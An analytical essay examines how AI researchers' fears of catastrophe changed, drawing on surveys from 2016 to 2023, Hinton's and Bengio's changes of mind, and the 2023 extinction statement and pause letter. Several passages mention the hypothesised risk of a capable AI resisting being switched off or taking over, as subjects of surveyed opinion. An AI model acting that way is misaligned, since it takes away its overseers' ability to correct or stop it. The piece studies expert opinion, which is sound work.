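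Amodei's own story shows how hard such accounts are to use as evidence. He was arguing with Yudkowsky about superintelligence in October 2013, apparently before he started working in AI, since he later told Baum in an interview that he had been in the field for only "a couple of years". But when Baum asked how he had become interested in safety, he talked about the failures of speech recognisers and Google's photo program, and then about reinforcement learning. He mentioned a few minutes later that he had known Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work for a while, but anyone counting recruits by their first answer would have recorded him as an engineer who came to safety through faults in the systems he was building. Researchers who prefer to explain safety through ordinary faults may well explain their own careers that way too.

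## Did researchers drawn in by near-term problems come to fear catastrophe?

Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about superintelligence years before they wrote about safety in engineering terms, so their cases can't show whether working on ordinary faults leads researchers to fear catastrophe.

A better test is whether people who took up a technical problem, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, without any particular worry about the future later came to fear catastrophe. Some famous researchers, most notably Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023, became frightened without having made safety their main work. Counting all these people as converts makes the engineering framing look much more persuasive than it was.

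### More support for safety, the same odds of disaster

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019. In all four surveys, respondents had to suppose that machines will one day match or outdo human workers at nearly everything. They then gave probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

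| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Want society to prioritise safety research more | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47–49% | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 17–20% | 68% | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68–69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) first reported the 2016 results, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* did the same for the 2022 results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared the 2022 and 2023 results with those from earlier years. The table gives ranges where the publications differ slightly.

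Support for safety research rose by about 20 points, while the typical researcher's estimate of the chance of disaster ended at the same level as it started. The rise in support is too large to be due to chance, even though only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022.

Part of the rise since 2016 could have come from a change of wording. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend. The 2016 definition had been about minimising the risks of AI, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Zhang's team warned in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the milder definition might explain the increase. But AI Impacts went back to the old definition in 2022 and got almost the same answer as Zhang's team, so most of the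 rise was probably real.

The rise in support also came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released almost four months after the 2022 survey closed. Support rose by only a point or two in the following year. This timing is consistent with the engineering framing having contributed to the rise, since the framing was meant to make safety respectable among people who did not fear extinction. It is also consistent with other causes, such as scandals over biased algorithms, and none of the surveys asked people why they wanted more safety research.

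The 2019 median of 2 per cent probably doesn't mean that researchers became less worried for a few years. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked most respondents about a less capable machine, one that outperforms the median paid worker at over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. Respondents may well have thought this less dangerous than a machine that is better than people at everything.

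Researchers could also accept that the larger problem was real without wanting to work on it. In 2022, AI Impacts showed some of them Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will pursue a badly specified goal and resist being switched off. Of these, 58 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 27 per cent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. In 2023, 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

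### The year of ChatGPT

If better AI systems frighten researchers, the effect should have shown up between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds about the risks of AI.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward their forecasts for advanced AI but did not become more pessimistic about the result. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023 they gave the same odds for 2047. The mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 9 per cent in 2016, 14 per cent in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. The share who gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

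Some of that fall may be due to people dropping out of the 2022 survey. Only 559 of its 738 participants answered this question, against nearly everyone in 2023, and those who quit early may have been less worried. If all 179 missing people would have answered zero, the 2022 mean would have been about 10.6 per cent, so dropouts could explain most, but not quite all, of the fall. Answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. A preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives respondents' mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as 15.7 per cent in 2022 and 16.2 per cent in 2023.

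These numbers are all rough. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's failure to control AI, the median answer was 10 per cent. When it asked about the same outcomes from AI of any kind, which includes loss of control, the median was 5 per cent. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

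Critics also object to the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how it would happen. Others suspected that worried people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which a small number of very worried people can raise a good deal.

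In the surveys, researchers wanted more safety work and expected powerful AI sooner, but were about as worried as before. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon".

### Why the average says little about individuals

The surveys took a new sample each time from a fast-growing field, so their averages alone can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds. If 100 researchers each put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, and 200 newcomers then join who put it at 20 per cent, the average rises to 15 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. If the original 100 instead all move from 5 to 15 per cent, and the 200 newcomers put the chance at zero, the average stays at 5 per cent.

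Turnover on this scale is realistic. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. About half therefore started in 2018 or later, too late for the 2016 survey and the first years of the engineering framing. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome varied little with seniority. If veterans had become more worried and newcomers had not, their estimates should have differed, so a large hidden change of that sort is unlikely.

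Finding out whether individuals change their views requires asking the same people twice. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people from the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match the forecasts of 49. As a group, these 49 had given even odds in 2016 that machines would outdo people at every task by 2062. In 2019 they put that date at 2076, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for views on catastrophe.

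In 2022, AI Impacts wrote again to everyone who had completed either earlier survey and asked them the same questions as before. Comparing each person's old and new answers would give the best available evidence of how individual researchers' fears changed after 2016, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. It would not explain why anyone's fears had changed unless the researchers were also asked what they had worked on between surveys.

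Zhang's team came close to asking this in the 2019 survey. Fifteen per cent of respondents said they were very familiar with AI safety, which the survey defined as having worked on it. The engineering framing was meant to produce such people, at least under the broad definition. The team reported familiarity with safety in one paper and respondents' estimates of the odds of disaster in the other. Comparing the two answers would show whether people who had worked on safety were more worried than their colleagues, but not whether they were already worried before they started.

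### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton and Bengio were both dismissive of the danger when they signed the 2015 open letter, according to *Diary of a Doomer*. They stayed dismissive for about eight years, during which safety became a respectable subject.

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views. He had long assumed that the brain learned better than artificial neural networks. GPT-4 made him doubt this because it had far fewer connections than a brain but knew much more than any one person. His other reason was that many copies of the same model can share whatever each of them learns, which people can't do.

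Bengio described his change of mind that August in an essay on his website. ChatGPT had led him to shorten his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. That year he put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent, in a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

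Safety research did matter to Bengio, but only after a new model had persuaded him that the subject was urgent. This gives the engineering framing a modest role that its defenders seldom claim for it, providing a technical literature for a prominent researcher to read once he became alarmed. He did not find that literature reassuring, and his account doesn't show whether it needed to leave out extinction.

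Yann LeCun had signed the same letter and seen the same models appear, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Yet Field gives him as an example of a researcher who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. So impressive new systems did not change the mind of everyone with that background, and the surveys suggest that most of the field did not become more afraid either.

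### People who did the work

Thomas Dietterich is the clearest case of a researcher who took up safety as a technical subject and stayed unconvinced. He thought the risk from superintelligence very small in 2015, when he received his grant for work on "unknown unknowns", and he later turned down AI Impacts' survey because of its "AI-doomer" questions. He gave no probability, but robustness research does not seem to have made him fear catastrophe. Yarin Gal, who called his own work AI safety but would not accept the label "AI existential safety", may be another case. Refusing a label is weaker evidence, since a person can worry about extinction and still think their own research is about something else.

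Safety work can also make people less worried, perhaps because those who study how to control AI see how much control they already have. Nora Belrose studied the inner workings of language models at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In a 2023 essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, she and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. They argued in part that engineers can examine and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

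Amodei, by contrast, seems to have become more worried about catastrophe. In 2017 he spoke of a "tail risk". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he later gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In between, he worked on safety, but he also helped build some of the most capable models in the world and founded a company to build more. We can't tell from his statements which of these experiences changed his estimate, or whether he had simply never put a number on the risk before.

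People who work on AI safety full-time fear different outcomes. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story of an AI that pursues the wrong goals and takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more concerned about extreme inequality, a collapse of institutions, or people gradually losing influence without any takeover. The interviewer cautioned that everyone they approached already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews can't show how many safety researchers do not.

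### Work, progress or selection

If people who work on safety are more worried than their colleagues, the work may have worried them, progress in AI may have worried them, or they may have chosen the work because they were already worried.

Selection alone can make fear of catastrophe much more common among safety researchers than in the field as a whole, without anyone changing their mind. If 100 of 1,000 researchers fear catastrophe, and 20 per cent of the worried ones take up safety work but only 4 per cent of the others do, there will be 20 worried safety researchers and 36 unworried ones. More than a third of the safety researchers will be worried, compared with a tenth of the field. If half of the unworried ones then move on to other subjects, the worried will be a majority of those who remain.

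People do sort themselves in this way when the subject is openly catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject began, attendees on average put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 per cent. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey had averaged 16.2 per cent. The question was worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

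Selection for people who already fear catastrophe should be weaker among researchers recruited through the engineering framing, because a benchmark for anomaly detection attracts people who like working on benchmarks. Vael Gates's interviews support this, since researchers who accepted the argument about wrong objectives were no more likely than the others to be interested in alignment research.

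The evidence that exposure to safety ideas makes researchers more worried is mostly correlational. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that people who had thought more about the risks considered an extremely bad outcome more likely, and Field found that people who knew the field's concepts were less inclined to dismiss the risks. In both surveys, the worry could just as easily have come first. The gap Gates found between reinforcement learning and computer vision researchers is slightly better evidence, since few people go into reinforcement learning because they fear extinction. But the groups were small, and accepting that an objective will be wrong is very different from expecting a catastrophe.

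Progress in AI is the explanation best supported by testimony, because Hinton and Bengio both said it changed their minds. It also explains when they changed their minds, which eight years of respectable safety research does not. But it is a poor explanation for the field as a whole, since researchers' forecasts of AI progress moved 13 years earlier in 2023 while their estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise.

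There is no good evidence that the work usually made researchers who came for the technical problems fear catastrophe. The available evidence is limited to a few individuals, whose views moved in different directions, and surveys in which support for safety research grew while the median estimated chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 per cent. Some recruits may have become worried without saying so, particularly if they learned from their recruiters not to discuss extinction in technical papers.

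## Did open talk of extinction drive researchers away, as had been feared?

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks kept existential risk implicit in a research agenda because he expected that discussing it openly would put readers off. Two years later he organised a public statement about human extinction, and many of the best-known people in machine learning signed it. If the prediction behind the earlier caution was sound, the statement should have reduced support for AI safety among scientists.

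### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement with a short preamble. The signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" ought to be a global priority, and they ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to speak about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window".

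Hendrycks kept the 2023 statement short on purpose. In a report carried by TechYes, he said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". The 2015 open letter had won signatures in much the same way, by making very few demands. People could sign the 2023 statement without saying how likely extinction was, when it might happen or what anyone should do about it, but they could not miss the word "extinction".

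More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out, according to Goudarzi (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff checked each signature by email or personal contact. The statement's web page displays 50 names and labels 29 of them (58 per cent) AI scientists. The organisers evidently put famous people at the top, so the share may be quite different further down the list.

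The 29 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both newly alarmed by recent models, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Dario Amodei and John Schulman, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with four others, also signed. So did Eric Horvitz, who in 2015 thought the risk of losing control of AI was very small. He may not have changed his mind, since a person can think a risk is small and still want governments to reduce it.

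According to the Center for AI Safety, no leaders from Meta had signed the statement, so presumably Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, had not. He had signed the 2015 letter, which did not mention extinction, so the organisers may well have lost one very prominent name by mentioning it. It is less clear that they lost any help, because LeCun had been dismissive of the danger all along.

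### A pause and a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 letter, later published two others that asked for much more than the extinction statement did. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It does not contain the word "extinction", but asks whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

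| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Danger it names | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | Extinction | Superintelligence |
| What it asks for | A pause of at least six months | Priority for reducing the risk | A conditional ban |
| Signatures reported early on | Over 1,000 | Over 350 | Over 700 |
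| Known share of AI researchers | None | 29 of the 50 names displayed | None |

The early figure for 2025 comes from AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), which counted scientists, politicians and celebrities together. The institute's website has since shown 134,015 signatures for that statement and 31,810 for the pause letter. We can't tell from these totals how many researchers agreed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signers of the 2025 statement, along with Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Max Tegmark says in the same announcement that "experts want to ban it", but nobody seems to have counted how many experts do. The Decoder saw the statement as a sign of how divided the field had become.

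### Signing without agreeing

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They got answers from 37, of whom 21 gave interviews. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. He valued the letter as a public declaration by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

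Many of their reasons were about engineering. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not "just build a bridge and let the public try it". He also worried that a system would optimise the objective it had been given rather than the one people meant. A month later, his name was on the extinction statement, so he evidently saw no conflict between talking about bad engineering and warning of human extinction.

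Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics in Johannesburg, went beyond the comparison with ordinary engineering. Programmers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he thought there might be a future with AI in which "you only have one shot". Andrew Critch had raised the same objection with the White House seven years earlier.

The interviews suggest that alarming passages did not put off every researcher who disagreed with them. But almost everyone Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed the letter, a bias they acknowledge. Anyone who found the letter ridiculous and decided to keep away from AI safety would probably not be in their sample. Signers could also agree with other parts of the letter, such as its warnings about propaganda and its call for watermarks on synthetic media.

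### Researchers who objected

Some of the angriest replies came from researchers whose work the pause letter had cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called the letter "fearmongering and AI hype" that drew attention away from exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms is too strong, since they praised its proposal to label synthetic media. They were also "dismayed to see the number of computing professionals who have signed", which is evidence against the fear that talk of catastrophe would drive such people away.

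Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cited, took existential threats seriously but objected to the institute's account of where they come from. She had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so.

The extinction statement annoyed Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who had studied under Bengio and helped develop machine translation. He told VentureBeat that such talk was "sucking the air out of the room" and left politicians with no proposals for handling the harms and benefits of present AI. He also disliked the effective altruism movement and the press's habit of treating Hinton and Bengio as heroes. Asked what he told other researchers about AI risk, Cho said he kept his predictions to himself and tried to show his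 students work with small but tangible benefits. If many supervisors did the same, safety research could lose students who never knew they had been steered elsewhere.

LeCun called fears of extinction "preposterous" and compared them to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a Nature editorial against "fearmongering narratives". Mollman (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez thought the fears distracted people from real risks, though Gomez had a commercial interest as head of the AI company Cohere. Other researchers, including Timnit Gebru and some from Google DeepMind, signed a counter-statement about present harms. One of its supporters, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson, cited a working group that called for urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future ones, VentureBeat reported.

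Most of these critics were unlikely recruits. LeCun had been a sceptic since at least 2015, and Gebru and her co-authors were already researching present harms. None of them said that a statement had made them drop plans to work on catastrophic risk.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a more awkward case for supporters of talking openly about extinction, because she signed the statement about it but also feared that focusing on it would shut out other researchers. She and Gyevnár raised that fear in their review of safety papers, where they also described a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" in the field. They didn't measure how many people it had put off.

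### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The most common objection to the statements was that they would make people care less about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of this objection, that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and distracts people from the damage AI is doing now. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, companies might still address present harms, because those are the harms that damage their brands.

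In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi directly tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

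Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but they do count against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry.

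Participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a doctoral student with one thesis to write has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of what to discuss. The participants were also members of the public who had just read some headlines. Researchers know more about AI, and their colleagues may judge them for the subjects they take seriously, so the experiments are very weak evidence of whether talk of extinction repels them.

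### Did anyone stay away?

The only direct report of people avoiding the field seems to come from Andrew Ng, who had once compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a Halloween 2023 letter in The Batch, he described high school students who had heard that AI might lead to human extinction and "don't want to be a part of that". They were taking courses designed by a company that his investment firm had backed. Ng gives no number, and he had heard this second-hand. The students were also wary of AI in general, not safety research in particular, and their fear of extinction might make it quite easy to interest them in preventing it.

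There is no sign that open talk of extinction drove researchers away in large numbers. AI Impacts found about as much support for safety research in late 2023, months after the extinction statement, as in 2022, and the number of people working full-time on technical safety kept growing. ChatGPT and new funding were increasing both support and staffing, which could have hidden some losses. Still, support should have fallen noticeably if the statements had repelled a large part of the field.

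### Would it have worked in 2015?

The best-known warnings of 2014 came from Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, none of whom built AI systems, and researchers responded with jokes about Mars. The warnings of 2023 came from Hinton and Bengio, just after GPT-4 became available to anyone with a web browser. The later warnings may have been better received because of who gave them, when they came, or both.

It would help to know how researchers treated insiders, such as Russell, who spoke plainly at the earlier date. He was already comparing the control of AI to the containment of a fusion reaction, and his reputation remained good enough that an official at the National Science Foundation sought him out. But Russell was a senior professor whose textbook his critics had probably studied. A doctoral student who said the same things in 2015 would have taken a much larger risk.

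Amodei seems to have considered his reticence temporary. In the August 2016 interview that Conn published, he told Seth Baum it was very important that researchers "for now" stick to the kinds of systems that already existed, and that this would leave them better equipped if more distant scenarios came up. He signed the extinction statement seven years later, when his company was building systems far closer to those scenarios. On this view, the right framing depends on the date, and the engineering framing was right for 2016.

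There is some evidence that the years of avoiding talk of extinction made researchers more receptive to it later. Hendrycks, Amodei and Schulman had all earned their colleagues' respect through technical work, some of it on safety, and Horvitz and Norvig had been on the scientific committee for the Puerto Rico conference. But the press release mostly listed achievements unrelated to safety, such as textbooks, AlphaGo and Turing Awards. Hinton, whose name came first, was alarmed by a new model and said so within weeks, without needing eight years of persuasion that safety was ordinary engineering.

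The evidence that reticence delayed the discussion is somewhat better. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of doomers, when many were worried in private. AI Impacts' survey from the summer of 2022 supports him, since nearly half of the researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Giving that answer in a survey is easier than signing a public statement, and Hinton and Bengio would probably have refused to sign one then. Still, because a statement published that summer would have had neither their support nor the help of ChatGPT, the response would have been a much better test of whether the word "extinction" drives researchers away.
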